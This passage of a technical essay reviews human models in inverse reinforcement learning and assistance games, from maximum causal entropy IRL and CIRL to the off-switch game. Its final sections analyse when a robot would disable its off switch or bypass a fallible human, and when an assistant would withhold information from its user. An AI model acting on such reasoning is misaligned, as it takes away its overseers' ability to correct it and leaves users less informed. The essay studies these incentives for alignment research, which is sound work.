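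This is evidence about people, but it supports a ranking of models more than it supports the exponential form. All 25 drivers shared one set of weights, so the model treats differences between drivers as randomness in each driver's choices. Since the outcome of every turn on the map was certain, the test can't show how people handle risk.

### When outcomes are uncertain

Suppose option A pays 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while option B pays 1 for certain. The expected values are 0.5 and 1. With β = 1, applying the exponential to expected values gives

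P(A) = exp(0.5) / (exp(0.5) + exp(1)) ≈ 0.38

The 2008 paper gives a tractable formula for uncertain environments, which multiplies the weight of each trajectory by the probability of the chance events in it. Option A can lead to either of two trajectories, with a total weight of 0.1 × exp(5) + 0.9 × exp(0) ≈ 15.7. Option B has a weight of exp(1) ≈ 2.7. The model therefore predicts that the person takes A with probability 15.7/18.5, or about 0.85.

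Raising β, which is supposed to make the person more rational, widens the disagreement. At β = 3, the person chooses A, the worse gamble, with probability 18% under the expected-value version and more than 99.9% under the trajectory-weighted version.

Ziebart and colleagues presented the formula as an approximation. Their exact version applies the trajectory rule to each possible set of chance outcomes, as if those outcomes were already settled, and averages the results. If A is going to pay, the person picks it 98% of the time, and if it isn't, 27% of the time, which averages to 34%. This is close to 38%, but it describes someone who knows the outcome before she chooses. The exact calculation is generally intractable, so they assumed that chance has little effect on behaviour and that the normalising constant is the same in every case. In this example the constant differs between cases,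 at about 151 if A pays and 3.7 if it doesn't.

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) explains what goes wrong. Weighting trajectories treats the person as if she could choose the outcome of a chance event in exchange for a penalty equal to minus the log of its probability. For A's reward of 5, the penalty is 2.3, which leaves 2.7, so A looks better than a certain reward of 1.

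The error also affects inference. Suppose the woman weighs expected values and takes A 38% of the time. A machine that weights trajectories can match this frequency only by estimating that the prize is worth about 2 to her, when it is actually worth 5.

### Causal entropy and the soft Bellman equation

The 2010 paper corrects this by maximising causal entropy instead. Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty about each action, given only what the person has seen by the time she takes it, so future states can't influence earlier actions. The feature-matching constraint stays, and the model takes the probabilities of chance events as given.

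The solution is a pair of equations, which the machine solves backwards from the last step:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

The person then takes action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). As in the 2008 model, the scale of the reward absorbs β. The second equation is the soft Bellman equation. Replacing its log-sum-exponential with a maximum gives the ordinary Bellman equation for a perfect planner. The log-sum-exponential applies only to the person's own choices, while the first equation takes an ordinary average over chance events. In the gamble, the Q-values are 0.5 for A and 1 for B, so the model predicts that the person chooses A 38% of the time.

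| Model | Exponential applied to | Hall: steps aside | Gamble: takes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL | Q-value, assuming perfect choices later | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, tractable formula | Reward of each trajectory | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Maximum causal entropy IRL | Soft Q-value | 0.67 | 0.38 |

The causal version matches trajectory weighting when each action has only one possible outcome, and it matches Bayesian IRL when there are no later choices to make. In a task with both random outcomes and later choices, all three can differ.

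The experiments in the 2010 paper used simulated agents. In one, three agents chased and evaded one another on a four-by-four grid, where an attempted move succeeded with a probability between 0.2 and 1. The causal model consistently predicted their actions better than a model that weighted trajectories. In another, a simulated mechanic repaired cars by adding normally distributed noise to the Q-values of the possible actions and picking the action with the highest result. The causal model predicted these repairs better than a model based on past frequencies.

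None of these agents followed the soft Bellman equation, so the results suggest that the method tolerates some mismatch. But the simulations gave the agents the correct odds and based their behaviour on expected values, so they could not have shown that people take long shots more often than the causal model predicts. Ziebart's (2010) doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, did use human data, including the taxi routes and several weeks of indoor pedestrian movement. The taxi routes can't distinguish between the causal and trajectory versions, because both make the same predictions when every turn has a certain outcome.

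### Inverse planning in cognitive science

Psychologists were working on a similar problem in the same years. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) models how people infer someone's goals from her actions. In the model, an observer expects others to plan approximately rationally, given their beliefs, and uses Bayes' rule to reason backwards from actions to goals. The paper lists inverse reinforcement learning among its keywords.

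This line of work used human data from the start. In *Bayesian Models of Human Action Understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) fitted a model to predictions that adult observers made in an experiment, and gave a qualitative account of inferences that infants make before they can talk. In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe tested several models in two further experiments, one on goal judgements made as the action unfolded and the other on judgements made in retrospect.

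All of these experiments measure the judgements of observers. A good fit is evidence that people expect approximately rational planning from one another, but that expectation could be wrong. If a neighbour watched the woman cross the hall in muddy boots and concluded that she didn't care about the rug, an accurate model of the neighbour would predict that conclusion, even if the woman had forgotten about her boots. In an assistance game, the robot is in the neighbour's position, so these experiments are better evidence about how a human would do the robot's job than about the person the robot serves.

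### Resolving ambiguity or describing people

The 2008 paper uses maximum entropy to choose among the many distributions over trajectories that have the same feature counts. The reward weights come out of the calculation. The argument doesn't require drivers to pick routes by an exponential rule. The 2010 paper also shows that, among all predictions made step by step from the same feature averages, the causal-entropy model has the smallest worst-case log-loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what happens.

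Still, Ziebart and colleagues wanted to predict human behaviour. They say that the problem of modelling drivers' route preferences motivated their 2008 work. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, a 2009 follow-up by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, presents the method as a model of human behaviour and reports preliminary experiments on how people use their time. Later writers often treat the model as a description of the person's goals. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says the method models the demonstrator as maximising her return plus an entropy bonus. The mathematics is the same, but the entropy is now part of what she is trying to maximise, whereas before it represented the modeller's ignorance.

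How much this matters depends on what the machine does with the reward function. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two purposes. One is imitation, where a false reward function is acceptable if it helps the machine copy the behaviour. The other is learning what a person really wants, and they give cooperative IRL as an example. Ramachandran and Amir had both purposes in mind, but their experiments used only simulated demonstrators.

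The gamble shows why an assistance game needs more than successful imitation. A robot that wrongly assigns the prize a value of 2 can still copy the woman's choices perfectly, taking option A 38% of the time. But suppose the robot could fetch her the prize for certain, and she would lose 3 in the process. By her own values she would gain 2 overall, but the robot would calculate a loss of 1 and not fetch the prize.

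## The human player in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In the models described so far, the person acts as if nobody were learning from her. The woman in the hall picks a route to get to the kitchen, and an onlooker learns about the rug only as a by-product. In an assistance game, she has a reason to teach the robot, because its later help depends on what it has learned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built their 2016 game, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), around this incentive. Fern and others had published an earlier model in 2014 that treated the human as part of the environment, so she could not teach on purpose.

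The definition of CIRL includes no model of how people choose. The 2016 paper uses the Boltzmann rule only to describe earlier IRL methods and as the robot's assumption about the human in the simulations.

### The game and its solution

A CIRL game consists of:

- a set of world states s
- a set of actions a_H for the human and a set a_R for the robot
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a_H, a_R)
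- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, and a reward function r(s, a_H, a_R; θ)
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count

The starting state and θ are drawn at random. Both players know the distribution of θ, but only the human sees its value. At every step, both players see the state, act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward. Both players' policies can depend on everything that has happened so far, but only the human's can also depend on θ. An optimal policy pair maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards.

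The human in an optimal pair makes no mistakes. She also considers how each action will change the robot's belief about θ, so she will accept a lower reward now if what the robot learns will more than make up for it later. She teaches because the two share a reward, so the designer doesn't have to add teaching as a separate goal.

Finding an optimal pair looks extremely hard, because each player has to plan around what the other knows. General algorithms for such problems take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the game to a problem with one decision-maker. Imagine a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a decision rule, such as "bring tomatoes if you want soup, and bread if you want a sandwich". The human applies the rule to her own θ, and the coordinator learns from what she does.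 If the rule is δ and she takes action a, the coordinator's belief b changes to

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) if δ(θ) = a, and 0 otherwise

The coordinator now faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single agent that can't see the whole state. Each hidden state is a pair (s, θ), so there are only |S| × |Θ| of them. The robot sees everything the coordinator sees, so the two have the same belief about θ. Some optimal policy pair therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief. The belief is a sufficient statistic, so the players can ignore how the robot came to hold it.

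The reduction assumes that the players can agree on their rules before the human learns θ, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality". One conference reviewer of their paper thought the proof was either wrong or unclear, although later work has built on the result.

### The expert who ignores the robot

Ordinary IRL corresponds to one way the human can play this game. Suppose the human demonstrates in a learning phase, and the robot then acts alone in a deployment phase. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call her strategy demonstration by expert if she takes the action with the highest immediate reward and ignores its effect on the robot's belief. The robot's best response is to infer θ by IRL and then maximise reward under the mean of its belief.

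*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats the "noisily expert" humans of Ramachandran and Amir and of Ziebart as variations on a fixed policy in which the human plans without considering the robot. On this view, β measures how reliably she carries out that plan. A low β makes her demonstrations erratic, but changing β never leads her to choose demonstrations that teach the robot.

A small example shows why she might want to. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. She makes two items, in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

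An expert makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. She picks one of each only at exactly 0.5, where all three choices tie. If the robot expects this, two staples tell it that θ lies between 0 and 0.5. The mean is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each. Her total reward therefore depends on her demonstration as follows:

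| Demonstration | Reward now | Robot's response | Reward later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 2(1 − θ) | 90 staples | 90(1 − θ) | 92(1 − θ) |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 2θ | 90 paperclips | 90θ | 92θ |

Making one of each is better for the human than making two staples when 92(1 − θ) is less than 51, which means θ > 41/92 ≈ 0.446. It is better than making two paperclips when θ < 51/92 ≈ 0.554. At θ = 0.49, making one of each loses her 0.02 immediately but gains her 4.1 from the robot's work. She therefore has a reason not to behave like an expert when the robot assumes she is one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from the assumption.

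The human still has an incentive to teach if the robot assumes she is a Boltzmann-noisy expert with β = 1. If she makes two staples, the robot's mean estimate of θ is now about 0.36, so it still makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each, it still makes 50 of each, so her payoffs are the same as before. But at θ = 0.49, the robot's model assigns a probability of about a third to her making one of each, whereas a teacher would always do so. If the assumed β is below about 0.34, the robot learns so little from any demonstration that it always makes 50 of each, and she gains nothing by teaching.

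Another reviewer asked whether the result depends on the two players having different abilities. It does in this example, because if the robot, like her, could make only two items, making one of each would never be strictly better for her. But in the paper's simulations the two players have the same moves, and teaching still helps.

### Teaching a maximum-entropy learner

In the simulations in "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", the human steers a robot around a grid for half the available time. The robot then starts from a random position and acts alone. The reward is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each centred on a known point of the grid. The robot uses maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that the human is noisily rational.

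Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two simulated demonstrators on 500 randomly drawn sets of weights. The expert simply maximised reward. The instructive demonstrator chose the trajectory ζ that maximised

θ · f(ζ) − η × ‖f_θ − f(ζ)‖²

where f(ζ) is again the feature counts, f_θ is the average counts that the robot would expect if θ were the true weights, and η sets how much reward she will give up in order to teach.

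The instructive demonstrator did better than the expert on all three measures. The main one was regret, the reward lost when the robot acted on its estimate of θ instead of the true value. In one illustrated example, the grid had two areas of high reward. The expert went straight to the better area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The instructive demonstrator visited both areas.

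Neither the expert nor the instructive demonstrator chose by the Boltzmann rule, though the robot assumed a noisily rational human. The instructive demonstrator's formula selects a single path that imitates the average behaviour of such a human, while the expert's path matches that average poorly. Some of the benefit of teaching may therefore come from compensating for the robot's false assumption, and the benefit might shrink if a noisy demonstrator could give many examples. One reviewer similarly asked whether the use of a single trajectory explained the results, and another objected that there were no data from real people.

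A follow-up experiment varied the β that the robot assumed, and the instructive demonstrator's regret was lowest at an intermediate value. When β is near zero, the robot learns almost nothing from her. When it is very high, the robot expects many different reward functions to produce the same path, so she cannot show which one is hers. The intermediate value makes her demonstrations most informative to the robot. It does not estimate how often people err, since the simulated demonstrator chose her path without random error.

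### A noisy human who teaches

People can teach and still make mistakes. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, modelled such a person by putting the Boltzmann rule into CIRL itself, citing Luce. If the robot has belief b, she picks an action with probability

P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

The Boltzmann formula keeps its usual form, but the Q-value now depends on the robot's belief. It is the team's expected reward after the human's action, including the benefit of what the robot learns from it. The robot uses the same formula as the likelihood when it updates its belief. Since the Q-values depend on how the robot interprets her actions, and that interpretation depends on the Q-values, an algorithm has to solve for both together, working backwards from the end of the task. Fisac and colleagues call this human "pedagogic" and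 the robot that expects her to teach "pragmatic".

In one example, the human wants to make soup, but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. On the second turn she waits. A pedagogic human who wanted salad would have added spinach, so the pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup. A robot that models her as an expert working alone fails to infer what she wants from the same actions.

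They also calculated how often the team would cook the right one of four recipes:

| Human | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Perfectly rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the robot's learning | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Teaches | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

The right recipe is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, so β = 1 describes a very careless cook who chooses certain success over certain failure by odds of only 2.7 to one. At β = 5, the odds are about 148 to one.

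Fisac and colleagues present their calculation as showing that value alignment is possible in practice, but it doesn't support a claim that strong, because the simulated human follows the robot's model exactly and knows what the robot believes. They acknowledge that a game can have several solutions. For example, a person could press a blue button to ask for a red object if the robot interprets it that way. The theory doesn't explain how the two would settle on a convention.

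### Solving the game for imperfect humans

The number of options the coordinator must consider grows exponentially with the number of possible goals, because a decision rule assigns a human action to every θ. With four actions for each player and four recipes as the possible goals, the coordinator has 4⁴ × 4 = 1,024 options at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces these to the robot's four actions. Because the human knows θ, an algorithm can calculate her response to any plan the robot might follow instead of trying every rule.

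Let σ be a plan in which the robot takes action a_R now and continues with plan v(a_H) after seeing her action. Write V(σ, s) for the value of the plan in state s, where the state now includes θ. Her Q-values are

Q(s, a_H, σ) = Σ P(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) × V(v(a_H), s′)

and the value of the plan is

V(σ, s) = r(s) + γ × Σ π(a_H | Q) × Q(s, a_H, σ)

where the second sum runs over her actions. The human model is π, which can be any rule that turns Q-values into probabilities. If she always picks the best action, the sum becomes a maximum, and Malik and colleagues prove that the method then finds an optimal robot policy. The Boltzmann rule fits the same equation, and so does ε-greedy choice. A person whose choices follow false beliefs about the world doesn't fit, because her actions don't depend on the true Q-values.

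On a problem with two ingredients and three recipes, the new method took 0.11 seconds and the standard one took 395 seconds. This speedup made it practical to test what happens when the robot has the wrong model of the human. The table gives the share of trials in which the team cooked the correct recipe out of four. "Alone" describes a human who acts as if the robot had nothing to learn.

| Actual human | Robot expects rational teacher | Expects Boltzmann teacher | Expects rational human, alone | Expects Boltzmann human, alone |
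|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Boltzmann teacher | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Rational, alone | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Boltzmann, alone | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

Success depended more on whether the human taught the robot than on what the robot assumed about the human. The robot in the last column makes the usual IRL assumption that the human is a noisy expert who ignores the robot. It did best with that kind of human and worst with all others.

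Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with 12 people, which they call very preliminary. The robot that expected teaching was only marginally more successful overall (p = 0.08), but clearly better with five possible recipes. Ten participants preferred it, but the experimenters had told them which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught, which may have affected their behaviour and ratings. Even so, many said they acted the same way with both robots.

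### Literal and pedagogic people

If some people teach and others don't, the designer has to decide which kind to expect. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, modelled both kinds with an exponential rule. The literal human follows the task reward, and a literal robot expects this kind of human. The pedagogic human also values raising the probability that a literal robot assigns to her true reward function. A pedagogic robot expects a pedagogic human.

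They prove a ranking for any game with shared payoffs. Write U for the payoff, H₀ and R₀ for the literal human and robot, and H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic ones. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The outer inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the human it expects. The middle inequality holds because the pedagogic human, by assumption, does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does. Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot is the safer choice, because a literal robot with a pedagogic human never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal human.

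That comparison is between different people, however, and a designer can choose only the robot. The four Boltzmann figures from Malik and colleagues follow the ranking. When the human is a teacher, the figure is 97% if the robot expects a teacher and 75% if it expects a noisy expert. When the human is a noisy expert, it is 48% if the robot expects a noisy expert and 41% if it expects a teacher. Expecting the wrong kind of human lowers the figure by 22 percentage points in the first case and 7 in the second, so a designer who thought the two kinds equally common should build the robot that expects teaching.

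Milli and Dragan's evidence from real people is a better argument for the literal robot. They used demonstrations from 60 online participants in an earlier experiment by Ho and others. Each participant moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, crossing three colours of tile that could each be safe or carry a 2-point penalty. One condition rewarded participants only for their own score. In the other, they also earned whatever a learner scored after watching them. The robot had to infer which of eight reward functions applied. The literal robot was more accurate in both conditions, although its lead with participants who were trying to teach was not statistically significant.

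One explanation is that people vary. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the participants in the teaching condition. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. They note that this explains only part of the gap, so people must also depart from the pedagogic model in other ways.

Giving the pedagogic robot a mixed model that predicted people's actions much better didn't improve its inferences. Milli and Dragan construct a small example in which one model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as another does, yet gives the true goals a lower posterior probability (0.125 against 0.148). The worse predictor infers the goals better because it happens to compensate for a prior that underestimates how common one of them is. A designer who picks a human model, or a value of β,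 by how well it predicts actions can therefore end up with worse estimates of reward.

### When the human can't see everything

CIRL assumes that both players see the whole state of the world. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and ask whether a helpful assistant would ever hide information from the person it serves. They find that it sometimes would, even if she is perfectly rational. If the assistant knows which versions of a program are compatible with her computer and can't tell her directly, it can help by removing the incompatible ones from the list she sees.

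A Boltzmann-rational human can give the assistant another incentive to withhold information. Suppose she must choose between two command settings. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which only identifies the better setting. With the summary, she compares an expected value of 4 with 0. At β = 1, she chooses correctly 98% of the time and earns 3.93 on average. With the manual, she almost always chooses correctly when the right setting is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, so she earns 3.86 on average. The assistant should therefore show her the summary. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every β above zero, there is a game in which the assistant has this incentive.

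The paper attributes the example's result to the manual being more complicated and so easier to misread, but the manual's length plays no part in the formula. The human does worse with the manual because the Boltzmann rule makes her careless when she knows that little is at stake. Hiding the stakes would help a real person only if that person makes mistakes for the same reason. A perfectly rational person would get a payoff of 4 with either document, so the assistant has a reason to withhold information here only because the human is modeled as Boltzmann-rational.

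### Human models in a larger game

Most of these games have only a few possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in the video game *Minecraft* without seeing the plan. Their algorithm trains a neural network to predict the goal and the human's next action, then uses the predictions to search for helpful moves. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) says that this method and Malik and colleagues' method perform well empirically, but that designing algorithms that provably learn to play optimally is an open problem.

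The assistant needs a human model to train with, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two were based on reward alone. One used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, with an entropy bonus to approximate Boltzmann rationality. The other used AlphaZero, which plans by searching ahead. Three used behaviour cloning, which learns to copy recorded human actions. The last three used piKL, which combines a cloned model with a search for actions that earn more reward. The recordings came from only five people and 18 building sessions.

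The table shows four of the models. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts the actions of people building alone, so lower is better.

| Human model | Cross-entropy | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (approximately Boltzmann) | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning, all recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

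Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight human models and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst, which the researchers attribute to modelling humans as rational or Boltzmann-rational. The assistants trained with piKL models did best overall.

This is strong evidence against the particular Boltzmann-like model Laidlaw and colleagues used, but weaker evidence against the exponential rule. After three minutes, the PPO model had finished 79% of the house and people had finished 25%, so the model was far too competent. A lower β might have brought it closer to human performance. Laidlaw and colleagues set the piKL model's balance between reward and imitation so that it built about as fast as people do. Its design also resembles the version of the Boltzmann rule that penalizes thinking, with habits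 learned from data.

Memory also improved the predictions. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed the part of the network that remembers earlier steps, the cross-entropy of the best cloned model rose from 1.89 to 2.13. Ramachandran and Amir assume a fixed policy, which rules out this dependence on earlier steps.

The test with real users used the assistant trained with the piKL model based on all the recordings. Sixteen participants each built a house alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They rated the piKL-trained assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with it than alone. Several were impressed that it learned from corrections, for example by removing several wrong blocks after they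 had removed one or two. This test didn't include an assistant trained with the Boltzmann-like model, so the evidence that such an assistant would help people less comes from simulated partners.

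## The off-switch game with a noisily rational human

The off-switch game is a very small assistance game in which a robot is considering one action, a human can switch the robot off, and the robot decides whether to leave the switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built it to examine the worry that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The robot's uncertainty about what the human wants can counteract this incentive, to an extent that depends on how often the robot expects her to decide wrongly. The researchers model her mistakes with the Boltzmann rule.

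### The incentive to defer

The robot moves first and has three options. It can act immediately, for example by disabling the switch, which gives the human a reward of U. It can switch itself off, which gives her 0. Or it can tell her what it plans to do and wait; she then either lets it go ahead (U) or presses the switch (0). As in any assistance game, the robot shares her reward but only she knows U, so the robot has a probability distribution over U.

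Write π(U) for the probability that she lets the action go ahead. The robot's incentive to defer is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

If Δ is positive, the robot waits. If Δ is negative, it acts when E[U] is positive and switches itself off when E[U] is negative. Subtracting the larger of two numbers leaves the smaller of the two differences, so

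Δ = min( −E[U × (1 − π(U))], E[U × π(U)] )

The first term compares waiting with acting only in the cases where the human would press the switch. A robot that would otherwise act should wait if the actions she would veto are bad on average. The same calculation applied in the washing-machine example, because disabling the switch amounts to deciding in advance to ignore her objection.

Suppose the household robot proposes to throw away the hall rug. It assigns a 70% probability to the woman wanting the rug gone (U = +3) and a 30% probability to her wanting to keep it (U = −3). Acting immediately has an expected value of 1.2. If she always decides correctly, the robot throws the rug away only when she wants it gone, so waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, and Δ is 2.1 − 1.2 = 0.9.

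Waiting is valuable only because the human's decision depends on U. If lightning shut the robot down with some fixed probability, waiting would be worth a fixed fraction of E[U], which is never more than the best alternative is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this comparison to explain why a robot that treats the human as a random part of its environment gains nothing by waiting.

### A rational human and a certain robot

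The first theorem covers a rational human, who lets the action go ahead when U is at least zero and otherwise presses the switch. The two terms in the second formula become the average loss she prevents and the average gain she allows. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

This holds no matter how confident the robot is. If it were 99% sure that she wanted the rug gone, Δ would still be positive, at 0.03. But the incentive is then small, and the theorem assumes that the robot loses nothing by asking her.

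A corollary covers a robot that is certain about U. With a single known value u, the formula reduces to

Δ = −u × (1 − π) if u > 0

Δ = u × π if u < 0

Neither expression can be positive, and each is zero only if she is sure to choose correctly. A robot that is certain of u is therefore indifferent about deferring to a rational human and strictly prefers to bypass anyone who might make a mistake. The published formula pairs each expression with the wrong sign of u. As printed, it implies that Δ is never negative, which contradicts the corollary. The corollary itself follows from the definition of Δ.

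### Adding Boltzmann noise

To model mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the logistic policy

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/τ))

This is the Boltzmann rule for a choice between two options worth U and 0. They call it "a very simple kind of suboptimality" and cite no source for it. The probability of a wrong decision is one half when U is 0 and about 5% when the magnitude of U is 3τ.

In the rug example, the policy gives these values:

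| Human | Chance she decides correctly | Value of waiting | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 100% | 2.10 | 0.90 |
| τ = 1 | 95% | 1.96 | 0.76 |
| τ = 3 | 73% | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| τ = 6 | 62% | 0.97 | −0.23 |

If p is the probability that she decides correctly, the formula simplifies to Δ = 3 × (p − 0.7). Δ changes sign at τ ≈ 3.54, where she is right 70% of the time, as often as the robot would be if it threw the rug away. Since both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the decision should go to whoever is right more often.

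That rule fails when the stakes are unequal. Suppose the robot believes an action has a 95% chance of being worth +1 and a 5% chance of being worth −9. At τ = 3, the woman would approve the good action only 58% of the time but veto the bad one 95% of the time. She would decide correctly about 60% of the time overall, while the robot would be right 95% of the time by acting. Yet Δ is slightly positive (0.03), so the robot defers, because she rarely approves the harmful action. If she were right 60% of the time whatever the stakes, Δ would be −0.11 and the robot would bypass her. The decision to defer here depends on the Boltzmann assumption that large mistakes are rarer than small ones.

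### What the Gaussian belief adds

For their second theorem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's belief about U is a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and variance σ². For such a variable and any smooth function f,

E[U × f(U)] = μ × E[f(U)] + σ² × E[f′(U)]

Setting f = π splits the value of waiting into two parts. If μ is positive, the robot's best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves

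Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − μ × (1 − E[π(U)])

where 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability that she presses the switch. If μ is negative, the best alternative is worth 0, and the second part becomes −|μ| × E[π(U)], where E[π(U)] is the probability that she lets the robot act. Both are probabilities that she overrules the robot's best guess, which the paper calls a correction. So in either case

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

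The first term is the robot's uncertainty multiplied by the human's responsiveness, which is how much more likely she is to approve an action when it gets slightly better. The last term is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections came at random.

The Gaussian belief produces this split, which holds for any smooth human policy. With the logistic form, π′ = π(1 − π)/τ, which is always positive. Her decisions therefore always contain some information about U, though less as τ grows.

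With both assumptions there is also an exact threshold. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that waiting is at least as good as the alternatives if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2τ)

For positive μ, Δ equals −E[U / (1 + exp(U/τ))]. The fraction 1 / (1 + exp(U/τ)) equals exp(−U/2τ) divided by a function symmetric about zero. Multiplying a normal density by exp(−U/2τ) rescales it and lowers its mean by σ²/(2τ). If the new mean is zero, positive and negative values of U cancel and Δ is zero.

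The shape of the robot's belief matters as well as its mean and variance. Its belief about the rug has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 7.56. If this belief were a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, the robot would stop deferring at τ = 3.15 instead of 3.54. With a rational human, Δ would be 0.60 instead of 0.90, because the normal distribution puts more probability on values near zero, where her decision makes little difference.

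Under the theorem, a higher σ² strengthens the robot's incentive to defer, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that too much uncertainty makes a robot ineffective, while too little makes it hard to correct. They examine this with a robot that gets a noisy signal of each customer's U. The robot produces the most value when its variance is the one that Bayes' rule gives. As the variance rises above that level, the robot's incentive to defer keeps growing but its value to the customer falls, and it falls faster when the robot has more actions to choose from.

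### A person who is cautious instead of noisy

Suppose instead that the woman distrusts the robot so much that she presses the switch whenever it asks. Waiting is then worth 0, so Δ is −1.2. A robot that assumes τ = 1 still calculates Δ as +0.76, so it asks, and she switches it off. It then puts the probability that she wants to keep the rug at 90%, but the correct figure is still 30% because her response contains no information about the rug.

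Changing τ would not fix the model. As τ grows, the logistic human's choices approach a coin toss and Δ approaches −0.6, so no logistic human judges as badly as this one. Under the logistic policy, she is as likely to veto an action worth +3 as to approve one worth −3, so the policy doesn't fit a person who errs mainly in one direction.

In this case the robot lets her switch it off because its model of her is wrong. A robot that knew how cautious she was would throw the rug away without asking, and she would be better off on average by her own values. A designer who cares more about keeping control than about the rug might therefore prefer the robot with the wrong model. The opposite kind of person approves whatever the robot proposes. Asking such a person has the same expected value as acting, so Δ is 0, but the robot that assumes τ = 1 still expects them to catch most of its mistakes.

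### Other beliefs and other kinds of error

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, argue that normal beliefs and Boltzmann choice are usually unrealistic, and they try to do without both. In their version, the human maximises her utility with some probability and otherwise minimises it. The robot needs only five numbers:

- p, the probability that the action is good
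- g, the average gain if it is good
- l, the average loss if it is bad
- r₁, the probability that she approves a good action
- r₂, the probability that she vetoes a bad one

Waiting is worth p × r₁ × g − (1 − p) × (1 − r₂) × l. (The theorem as printed has r₂ where 1 − r₂ should be, but the proof has it right.) Waiting is better than acting if

(1 − p) × r₂ × l > p × (1 − r₁) × g

The left side is the harm she prevents and the right side is the benefit she blocks. Because r₁ and r₂ are separate, the formula can describe the cautious woman, who has r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 1. This gives 0.9 − 2.1 = −1.2, as before.

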